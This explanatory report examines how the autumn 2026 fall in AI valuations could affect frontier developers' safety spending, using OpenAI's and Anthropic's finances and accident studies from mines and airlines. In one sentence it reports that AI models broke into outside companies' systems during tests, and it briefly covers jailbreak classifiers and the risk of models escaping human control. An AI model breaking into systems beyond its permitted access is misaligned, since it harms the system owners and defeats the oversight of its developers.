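# Commercial pressure on safety spending when returns on AI investment fall

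## What safety spending is and how returns on AI investment can fall

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable yet built. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind and xAI. Their models run on specialised chips in large data centers, and developers often have to reserve this computing power ("compute") years before they know how much customers will use. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

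AI companies pay people to keep their models from doing harm, and the money comes from the same budget as the models themselves. The return on AI investment is the profit earned, or expected, per dollar spent on chips, data centers, training and staff. When it falls, a developer has to cut something. Safety work might be cut early because little revenue can be traced to it. Or companies with less money might train fewer dangerous models and feel less need to hurry. Which of these happens became a practical question in autumn 2026, when the market value of AI companies began to fall while their models kept getting more capable.

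### Four ways of paying for safety

Safety spending here means whatever a developer gives up to reduce harm from its models, most obviously salaries. A rough count by Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, reportedly found about 373 full-time safety staff at four labs, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

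The second form of safety spending is computing power. Safety researchers need chips to run experiments, which leaves fewer for the teams building the next model. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's statement that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work.

Safety can also take time. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A developer can also forgo revenue by not selling a model it has already built. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after the model performed poorly in safety evaluations.

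A single measure often imposes several of these costs on a developer at once. Anthropic's misuse classifiers screen conversations for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. According to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), the company's early evaluation found that the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also used a meaningful amount of extra compute and refused some harmless requests that customers wanted to pay for.

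The kind of harm the money is meant to prevent also matters. Product safety deals with harms that a customer or a court can trace to the product, such as a wrong answer, a leak of private data, or a chatbot that makes a teenager's depression worse. Work on catastrophic risk deals with models that help someone build a weapon or that escape human control. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* draws a similar distinction between the routine risks that any growing company lists and the extraordinary risks of frontier models.

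Product safety earns back part of its cost, because customers who get hurt leave and some sue. Preventing catastrophes brings no such commercial return. The victims of an AI-assisted pandemic, for example, would mostly be people who never bought anything from the developer, and no company could compensate them. Spending on product safety is therefore likely to survive a fall in returns better than spending on catastrophic risk, and a single figure for "safety" can hide a shift from one to the other.

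Investors began asking about loss of control after models broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate issue was what "model misbehavior" meant for whether the AI companies could scale. Anthropic makes a broader bet in its draft prospectus, where it wrote that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy systems. It also called the returns on its safety investments unclear in the same document, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

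### What developers disclose, and what outsiders cannot measure

That draft gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic called safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive talent and safety.

The 6% is therefore the best number available for any frontier developer, but it is self-reported and covers a single week. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI systems themselves. When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which lowers both shares. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gave the result as 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources", but the figures cover only research compute. They can't be used to work out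 what share of all Anthropic's computing, including what serves customers, goes to safety.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. The plan included examining how the company divides compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR had reached any conclusions about it, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI progress.

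Even a willing company would find it hard to account for its safety spending. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what tracking a developer's use of compute would require. The developer would log every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the user, the model and the data. Someone would classify each job as capabilities work or something else, and auditors would then test the log. Dean and Larsen concede that their baseline version would not be reliable if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further measures. That may be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capabilities research, such as the fall from 66% of compute to 20% in their worked example, but it would be imprecise for tracking a safety share that is itself in single digits.

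Other estimates use public information. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected the titles and dates of the labs' publications and used a language model to sort them into safety, capabilities and other work. This shows trends in each company's publishing rather than its spending. A short blog post counts the same as a year-long project, and a lab that stops publishing its capabilities research for commercial reasons will appear to have shifted toward safety.

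There are no figures for the time and revenue a company gives up for safety, since both depend on what would have happened otherwise. A company can describe an ordinary engineering delay as caution. It can also have reasons to understate its caution. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found Anthropic "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in its public prospectus, which was written for people deciding whether to buy its shares.

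The share of spending that goes to safety can also change differently from the amount, which will matter for any claim about cuts. Anthropic's computing costs rose almost fourfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so a constant percentage for safety would have meant almost four times as much money. In a contraction, a developer that cancels a big training run and leaves its safety team unchanged will report a higher safety share without spending more on safety.

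### Three ways for the return to fall

A developer gains from one more unit of compute as long as

*extra capability per unit of compute × extra revenue per unit of capability > cost of a unit of compute,*

where the cost includes interest, or whatever else investors ask for the use of their money. Each term can go wrong by itself. In a **technical slowdown**, further compute buys less capability than it used to. In a **revenue shortfall**, capability keeps rising but customers pay less for it than the developer had planned. In a **capital shortage**, money becomes dearer or harder to get, whatever the product does. All three make it sensible to buy less compute. Their effects on safety differ, and the easiest place to see this is the decision to hold a finished model back for another month of testing. The cost of that month is roughly

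*λ × (M + q × L).*

M is the profit the new model would have earned in the month. L is what the developer loses if a rival gets ahead in the meantime, and q is the chance of that happening. λ (lambda) measures how badly the developer needs cash now. It is 1 for a company with plenty of cash and higher for one that may run out. When M or L falls, caution costs less, and the resulting increase in safety is the opportunity-cost effect. When λ rises, delay costs more and less money is left for salaries and compute. The resulting decrease in safety is the financing effect.

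In a technical slowdown, M and L both shrink because each developer's next model is barely better than its last. Developers then have less reason to rush. The danger also grows more slowly, so a fixed safety budget covers more of it. Competition would probably shift to price and convenience.

A revenue shortfall is a harder case. M falls, but L may stay high, since a developer can believe that whoever leads in three years will take the market even if this year's sales are disappointing. Losses push λ up. Meanwhile, the models keep becoming more capable of harm, so the need for safety work grows without any increase in the money for it.

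In a capital shortage, customer demand may be as strong as ever. M and L hold up, but λ rises only at companies that depend on outside money, making every form of safety spending harder for them to afford at the same time. A rival with cash in the bank may be unaffected.

The three can trigger one another. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue, which implies that a technical slowdown would lead to a revenue shortfall. But a revenue shortfall does not imply a technical slowdown. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (December 2025) cited a report that OpenAI was finding that improvements in its models mattered little to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions the existing models already handled well. The year's large gains were in coding agents, which most people never use. Revenue can therefore lag behind capability even when nothing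 is wrong with the research, and a fall in share prices alone is not enough to tell which of the three caused it.

### Which had happened by December 2026

There was no sign of a technical slowdown. The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) came out. Scores for non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year. From the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 to September 2026, the rate was about 16 points a year. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Globaia. That is above either trend line, but one model doesn't establish a trend, and Epoch revises older scores as it adds new ones.

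This index can rise steadily even as returns to compute diminish. Developers have been increasing training compute roughly four- to fivefold every year. If compute were the only cause of the gains, a rise of 14 points a year would mean that each point took 10 to 12% more compute than the one before. Diminishing returns of that sort are normal in this field, and developers plan for them. In a technical slowdown, the same proportional increase in compute would produce fewer points than before.

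METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI progress there has sped up instead. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that roughly 80% of the speedup came from using AI in the research. It saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind on that several times and said it had no confidence in the conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

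There are decent reasons to discount this speedup. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Adding other labs' models to the trend reduces the speedup to 1.4. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, granted that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up and no change in the rate; the case for acceleration relies on unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder for others to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But even if all these objections are right, progress has continued at its old pace rather than slowed.

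The evidence from revenue is less clear. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic then reported $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% in three months. That compounds to about 4.4-fold over a year, well short of its earlier tenfold annual growth, and Mowshowitz called it "not good growth". He attributed much of the slowdown to Anthropic's models being weaker for a time relative to OpenAI's, and thought growth was likely picking up again in the fourth quarter. One large developer therefore fell short of expectations, at least partly because customers had a better alternative, which is weak evidence that demand for AI in general is flagging.

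Valuations had fallen, so new capital was likely to come on worse terms. The effect depended on the company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, but had compute commitments (contracts to pay for capacity in future years) of roughly $800 billion. It was in no danger of missing payroll, but it could not meet those commitments without much more revenue or new capital.

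### Two opposed predictions

On one view, falling returns put pressure on safety spending. Hardly anyone has argued this at length for AI developers, but Anthropic's account of itself contains the premises. It says that its funds are limited, that safety competes for them with compute and talent, that the returns on safety are unclear, and that its revenue depends on regularly releasing new models. When budgets tighten, spending with unclear returns is the natural thing to cut. Shareholders could add to the pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes a hypothetical in which OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot and analysts decide that Anthropic had been slow and too safe, even if the company believed it had made the right call.

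The opposing view is that the boom is the problem. Diehl, in *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, describes the industry as "an arms race fueled by speculation" and expects a crash to send engineers back to solving specific problems for specific customers. He is concerned more with waste than catastrophe, but his argument also applies to safety. Some analysts told Wang and Soni that no leading lab would slow down while valuations can change with each release. If so, falling valuations would remove part of the reason to hurry. Events during the boom also support this view. While money was plentiful, Anthropic revised its safety policy so that it would no longer hold back a new model on its own merely because it did not yet know how to make it safe. Fortune (2026) attributed the change to competition.

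Diehl also relied on a claim that technical progress was stalling, which the 2026 measurements contradict. This weakens the relief argument, because relief is most plausible when technical progress slows and the next model promises less reward and less danger. In late 2026, developers seemed instead to face uncertain revenue and more expensive capital while capabilities kept improving. The squeeze argument has a gap too, since it assumes that money bought safety when returns were good, and nobody can show how much it bought from one week of self-reported data.

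Much of the disagreement is about what limited safety spending before the bust. A bust makes things worse if the limit was money, but it might help if the limit was fear of falling behind and rivals are affected too. The answer may differ among the four forms of safety spending. Researchers and chips cost money, while delaying or withholding a model mostly weakens a developer's market position, so the same developer could lay off safety staff and still find it easier to wait a month before a release.

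## How a fall in returns reaches a developer's budget

A fall in share price affects many AI developers, even though it doesn't directly reduce their cash, because they spend more than they earn and need investors to cover the difference. They have also committed to buying computing power for years ahead, in amounts they chose when expectations were higher. How soon this puts pressure on safety budgets depends on how much cash a developer holds and how much of its spending it can still stop.

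### The correction of autumn 2026

AI shares began to fall in early October 2026. By 19 November the Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, had fallen more than 11%, according to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). It fell another 5.28% the next day, wiping out its gains for the year. An AFP analysis carried by Daily Sabah found that seven of the largest technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, had lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a month and a half.

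Doubts about whether AI spending would pay off explain only part of the drop. One analyst told AFP that the midterm elections had changed investors' mood, because voters in many places faced ballot measures to restrict data centers. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of how much expected returns had changed.

By December, the correction had lowered AI companies' valuations without reducing their spending. Profit forecasts and spending plans kept rising. Mint reports that after the end of September, analysts raised their forecast of the chip designer AMD's earnings over the next 12 months by 23%, while its share price fell 31%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Amazon signaled that their capital expenditure (capex), mostly on data centers and chips, would grow again in 2027. These increases offer limited reassurance, because chip makers' expected profits come largely from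 the capex planned by companies like Alphabet and Amazon, and that capex earns a return only if customers eventually pay for what the chips produce.

### OpenAI's missed target and smaller round

OpenAI disappointed investors twice in the autumn, and the first time was largely a misunderstanding. On 29 September, a source told Reuters that the company's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was approaching $70 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*. The Financial Times then saw documents for OpenAI's backers that put the run rate close to $50 billion at the end of September.

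There are two accounts of the gap between OpenAI's revenue figures. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, to make comparison with Anthropic easier. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) attributes the gap to investors, who heard that revenue had grown 70% and applied this to a $40 billion figure from August.

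OpenAI's later results fit the lower run rate of $50 billion, not the higher one of $70 billion. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company took in about $10 billion in the third quarter. If its annualized revenue had risen steadily by 70% over the quarter to reach $50 billion, it would have taken in almost exactly that amount. If the same growth had brought it to $70 billion, it would have taken in about $14 billion. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other AI companies had fallen on 8 October after the lower figure came out.

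The second disappointment was a real one, described in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (2026). People familiar with the matter said OpenAI ended November with a run rate of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. That implies a target of a little over $60 billion. The same people attributed much of the shortfall to the lackluster debut of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

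Demand for AI in general had not stalled. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. The two companies calculate run rates differently, so the levels are hard to compare, but Anthropic's was growing quickly while the other company's was flat.

Investors responded by offering OpenAI less. In September, OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December, it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investor interest had fallen short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) reports that OpenAI had raised the first $11 billion of the $20 billion in November.

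The lower valuation makes little difference by itself. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI has to give up 1.6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, compared with 1.4% at $1.4 trillion. The missing $10 billion matters more, since it would have covered most of a quarter's losses. A correction of this size seems to hurt a developer mainly by making some investors unwilling to invest at all.

OpenAI also postponed its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, from 2026 to the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns. He said so before the worst of the correction, which supports his explanation, but outsiders cannot tell how much weak demand for the shares contributed to the delay. OpenAI will now have to wait longer for its largest potential source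 of new money.

### Anthropic's listing

During the same correction, Anthropic raised more money than any company before it. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer. News reports put the proceeds at $81 billion, $91 billion or $107 billion. The share counts in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) account for most of the difference.

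| Part of the sale | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 956.4 million new shares | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| 23.6 million shares owned by the founders | $2.0 billion | The founders |
| 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale could buy | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| Private placement with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others | $26 billion | Anthropic |

The new shares and the founders' shares come to $81.3 billion, and the private placement brings the total to $107 billion. AFP's figure of $91 billion matches the new shares plus the banks' extra shares. According to EconoTimes, the banks bought all of the extra shares, so with the placement Anthropic should have received about $117 billion before fees. However, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* includes the placement in the $81.3 billion, while KRCU and Head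 Topics treat it as additional. If Asianet Newsable were right, Anthropic would have received about $91 billion.

Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that the first trade on 19 November was at $111.50. The price then fell below $83 and recovered to 45% above that level by early December. Those swings did not change how much cash Anthropic had, and the founders kept 50.1% of the vote on key matters, which limits what disappointed shareholders can demand.

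The press has also reported Anthropic's third-quarter result as both a loss and a profit, and both figures are correct. The company made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It also reported "adjusted" operating income, which leaves out certain costs, of $2.5 billion. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), the quarter's costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. The adjusted figure is the better guide to cash, and the 15% margin it implies replaces the 11% that circulated before the company amended its filing.

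The much larger net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is almost useless for judging the budget, because about $94 billion of it came from a rise in Anthropic's valuation, which increased the accounting value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

OpenAI's operating loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion. Anthropic could roughly cover its own running costs, while OpenAI needed outside money or its reserves.

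### Borrowing, and companies with other businesses

A developer that can't sell enough shares can borrow, and Anthropic acknowledged that it might need to do so even after its listing. But by early autumn borrowing costs had risen for technology companies generally, and a developer must repay a loan on a fixed date whether or not its next model sells. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its liquidity and make it more likely to default on its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit.

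Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta pay for AI with money from advertising, cloud computing and other businesses. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to a company that earned large profits before it sold any chatbot. Anthropic, by contrast, gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so it would have no other large source of revenue if AI sales fell.

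This cushion had become thinner. The free cash flow of the biggest data center builders (the cash their businesses generate minus capital spending) turned negative in the summer and early autumn of 2026. They too needed lenders or shareholders to pay for part of what they were building. But their cash flow was negative mostly because they had chosen to build so much, and they could make it positive again by ordering less. OpenAI would still lose money if it stopped expanding, unless it also cut the cost of its existing operations.

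The big companies are also exposed to the developers. OpenAI accounts for about half of the computing that Oracle has contracted to supply but not yet delivered, an analyst told Reuters. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent it computing power and resell its models. If AI earns less than expected, the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives. A supplier would then be losing money on its own AI investments just when a developer asked for help. Google's other businesses protect Google DeepMind well against a bad year for Google's AI products, but less well against a bad year for the whole industry.

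### Compute commitments

Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It booked too little for the third quarter and had to buy $5 billion worth at short notice and at much higher prices, which The Tribune reports was the main cause of its operating loss. A developer can therefore have good reason to make large commitments, because a shortage forces it to pay more or turn customers away, but it pays for idle chips if it commits to too much.

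Anthropic's reported spending commitments grew with each document. A draft prospectus in September showed $518 billion over a decade. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic would owe about 80% of that amount whether or not customers used the capacity. After the public filing on 26 October, Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, counted contracts worth up to $807 billion. A week later, Anthropic amended the filing and gave a total of $895.4 billion as of 30 September, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months and $447.5 billion before December 2030.

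Anthropic's spending commitments are not all equally binding. It has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI unit about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, but from 2027 it can leave that contract with 90 days' notice, Hindustan Times (2026) reports. Leaving would save about $37 billion a year. Anthropic also plans to spend a further $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips, which the total leaves out because the deal has no fixed dollar amount, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

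Anthropic has contracts that run into the 2030s, but the revenue needed to pay for them can disappear much faster. Most customers pay for what they use, many have no long-term contract, and a customer can cut its use of Claude in an afternoon. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. "Our top customers may vary spend levels period to period," the company wrote in its amended prospectus, as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

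### When the cash would run out

OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If it can spend all of that and keeps losing $10.9 billion a quarter, it would have about three years to fix its business before the reserves run out.

The quarterly loss leaves out $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its staff in shares, according to Kommersant, citing the *WSJ*. Leaving it out is reasonable for a cash calculation as long as employees want the shares. If the correction made them insist on cash, the loss would be $13.5 billion a quarter and the reserves would last less than ten quarters.

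The bigger problem is that OpenAI has promised to spend far more than it does now. It has about $750 billion in compute commitments through the end of the decade, an average of about $188 billion a year over four years. In the third quarter, its total costs, including salaries, ran at about $84 billion a year. For its loss to stay constant, revenue would have to grow about as fast as these bills.

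The table shows how much the answer depends on the schedule, which OpenAI has not published. Each row starts with $130 billion in January 2027, because the $11 billion raised in November covers roughly one more quarter of losses. The second and third rows hold revenue at $50 billion a year and leave out every cost except compute, so they understate the losses.

| What OpenAI pays | When the reserves run out |
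|---|---|
| Losses stay at $10.9 billion a quarter | End of 2029 |
| Commitments fall due evenly, at $188 billion a year | December 2027 |
| Commitments rise each year, from $75 billion to $150, $225 and $300 billion | January 2029 |

The rising schedule is hypothetical, but payments are more likely to rise in a similar way than to stay level, because data centers take years to build. Anthropic's commitments rise from $70 billion in the first 12 months to an average of almost $120 billion a year until late 2030.

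OpenAI could plausibly meet its commitments through revenue growth. Ignoring all other costs, its reserves and four years of flat revenue would leave it $420 billion short, while revenue growth of about 50% a year would cover the commitments. With $40 billion a year of other costs, roughly half of what it spends now, the required growth is about 63% a year. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter alone and then hardly at all for two months, and its finances depend on which pace turns out to be typical.

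The same calculation looks much better for Anthropic. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing should have raised that to almost $250 billion. If its revenue stays at $81 billion a year, it buys no compute beyond its commitments, and its other costs are $20 billion a year, slightly above the third-quarter rate, it would have about $55 billion left in December 2030. Without the listing, it would have been about $60 billion short. The margin is still not large, since either revenue a sixth lower or the planned purchases of Google's chips would use it up.

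Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. A company that only paid its bills until 2030 would still be a terrible investment at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and would struggle to raise money again.

A developer's need for cash begins to affect its decisions well before the cash runs out, because investors can make the same financial calculations as the company. A developer that expects to need investors in 2028 has to look financially healthy in 2027. In the formula for the cost of delay, λ is the urgency of a developer's need for cash. In December 2026, λ was probably still close to 1 at Anthropic but had probably started to rise at OpenAI, even though OpenAI could pay its bills for at least another year.

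### What a manager can still change

Suppose OpenAI's managers had to reduce its losses next quarter. They couldn't do much about contracts that require payment regardless of use. They could stop short-notice purchases of compute, cancel the contracts that allow it, renegotiate others, hire fewer people, dismiss some, or try to bring in more revenue. Even in 2025, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The part of the budget managers can change quickly is much smaller than the total, so a modest shortfall can force deep cuts to it.

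Safety staff belong to that part, but dismissing them would save very little. Olson counted about 200 at OpenAI. If each cost $2 million a year, which is a guess and probably a high one, they would cost $400 million in total, or about 1% of OpenAI's annual losses and less than a day of the average compute commitment. A developer in financial trouble therefore has no strong financial reason to single out its safety team. The team is more at risk from cuts across all departments, or from managers who want to show investors that they are concentrating on products.

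If a developer has to pay for its chips anyway, cancelling a safety experiment saves almost no cash. It only frees the chips for other work, and how much that is worth depends on demand for computing. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so in late 2026 it could have used any chip it gave to safety researchers to serve paying customers instead. If demand fell below the amount of computing it had committed to buy, some chips would sit idle, and safety researchers could use them at almost no extra cost.

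A developer with idle chips could also rent them out or use them to train its next model. Renting might not bring in much. Andy DeVries of the research firm CreditSights estimates that data center operators have committed to build 171 gigawatts of new capacity, against forecasts of 83 gigawatts of additional demand by 2030. If he is roughly right, many companies would be trying to rent out spare chips at the same time. Training would be the more likely use, especially at a developer that blamed its weak sales on a disappointing model.

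## What happens to safety in other industries when cash or demand falls

No frontier developer has yet gone through a long bust, but mines, factories and airlines have gone through many, and economists have studied their accidents. The studies find both the financing effect, which makes firms more dangerous when cash is short, and the opportunity-cost effect, which makes them safer when their product sells for less. A fall in returns on AI investment could cause both at once, so it matters which effect is larger and for which firms.

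### Why theory cannot say which effect wins

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, put both effects into a model of a mine. The mine sells its output, *q*, at a price, *p*, that it cannot influence. Its accidents, *A*, rise with output and fall with training, *T*, and safety equipment, *E*. Training takes miners away from production, so a mine that wants more output trains them less. The mine picks the output and the equipment that maximise

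*p × q − κ × A(q, T(q), E) − R × E.*

Here κ (kappa) is what an accident costs the mine through insurance, bad publicity and the higher wages workers expect for dangerous work. R is the price of equipment, including the cost of borrowing to buy it, so R rises when the mine's finances get worse.

Suppose the price of the metal falls. The mine digs less, stays out of the riskiest sections and has more time for training, all of which reduce accidents. But lenders see the mine as a weaker borrower, so R rises, the mine puts off replacing worn-out machinery, and accidents increase. Either effect can be larger in the model, depending on how easily the mine can change its output and how much safety it gets from an hour of training compared with a dollar of equipment.

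The predicted effect is simpler when a mine loses cash but the metal price doesn't change. An hour of digging is worth as much as before, so the mine has no new reason to slow down, but equipment is harder to afford and accidents rise. This prediction assumes that output, training and equipment affect accidents independently. Otherwise, a mine with bad equipment might dig less, and accidents could rise or fall.

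An extra month of testing at an AI developer roughly corresponds to training in other industries, and safety researchers' salaries to equipment.

Maksimovic and Titman argued in 1991 that firms in financial trouble have another reason to cut quality, because a good reputation is worth less to a firm that may not survive to benefit from it. Suppose a firm can save $10 million by skimping on something buyers cannot see, but there is a 20% chance that they will find out later and the firm will lose $100 million of future business. If the firm has a 90% chance of surviving that long, its expected loss from skimping is $18 million, which is more than it saves. If its chance of survival is 40%, the expected loss is only $8 million, so skimping is profitable. The owners of a nearly insolvent firm also have less to lose from a lawsuit, which gives them more reason to skimp.

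The argument works less well for harms that buyers will probably never trace. If the chance of discovery in the example were 5%, even the healthy firm would expect to lose only $4.5 million, so it would skimp in good times too. A bust could therefore weaken the safety work that firms do to protect their reputations, such as preventing embarrassing chatbot answers. It could have little effect through this channel on work against catastrophic risk, because firms probably never did much of that work for the sake of reputation.

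### When firms run short of cash

The classic evidence comes from airlines. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accidents of 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

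This estimate is only marginally significant because airline accidents are rare. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years. Good management is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that more profitable airlines are safer.

Smaller airlines accounted for most of the link between profits and accidents in the sample. Rose also studied incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no serious injury or damage, at 26 carriers between 1981 and 1986. Each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small carriers and 2 to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones. At the largest carriers, profits had no clear link with accidents, and reported incidents increased with profits. Rose suggests that large airlines may raise money more easily or face tighter supervision.

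Her main estimates also exclude the effects of anything that hit all airlines in the same year, such as a recession. They apply to an airline that is doing worse than its competitors, as OpenAI was in late 2026 when its revenue stalled and Anthropic's kept growing. They are a poor guide to years when the whole industry does badly.

In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% gap between an airline's performance and its profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Charles and colleagues cite a similar result by Caskey and Ozel, who found more injuries at listed companies that just met earnings expectations than at companies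 that missed them or beat them comfortably. A manager close to a target can reach it by saving a little on safety, but those savings are too small to help a manager far below it. Anthropic has faced quarterly earnings expectations since its listing in November 2026.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used injury records from 25,380 American workplaces at 2,251 firms from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points relative to its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year, and injuries serious enough to make a worker miss a day rose by 6.5%. Injuries were not linked to debt that firms took on later, so the accidents were probably not causing the debt. However, a firm's cash and cash flow no longer predicted injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

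Firms choose how much to borrow, and the choice may reflect other things that affect safety. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed a firm's cash for reasons unrelated to accidents. The table gives the estimated change in injuries when a firm's cash flow changes by one standard deviation, or about 15% of its assets.

| Event | Effect on cash | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
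|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Firms with profits abroad gained | 8.7% fewer | With comparison workplaces from the same industry, significant in only one of two statistical models |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Firms with a lot of debt falling due lost | 11.9% more | The two groups of workplaces already differed, including in their injury trends |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil companies gained when oil rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 affected workplaces, at 19 firms |

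None of the three would be convincing alone, but they have different weaknesses and still agree, which is hard to explain unless cash affects safety. The sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction, because Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each event gave firms or took from them.

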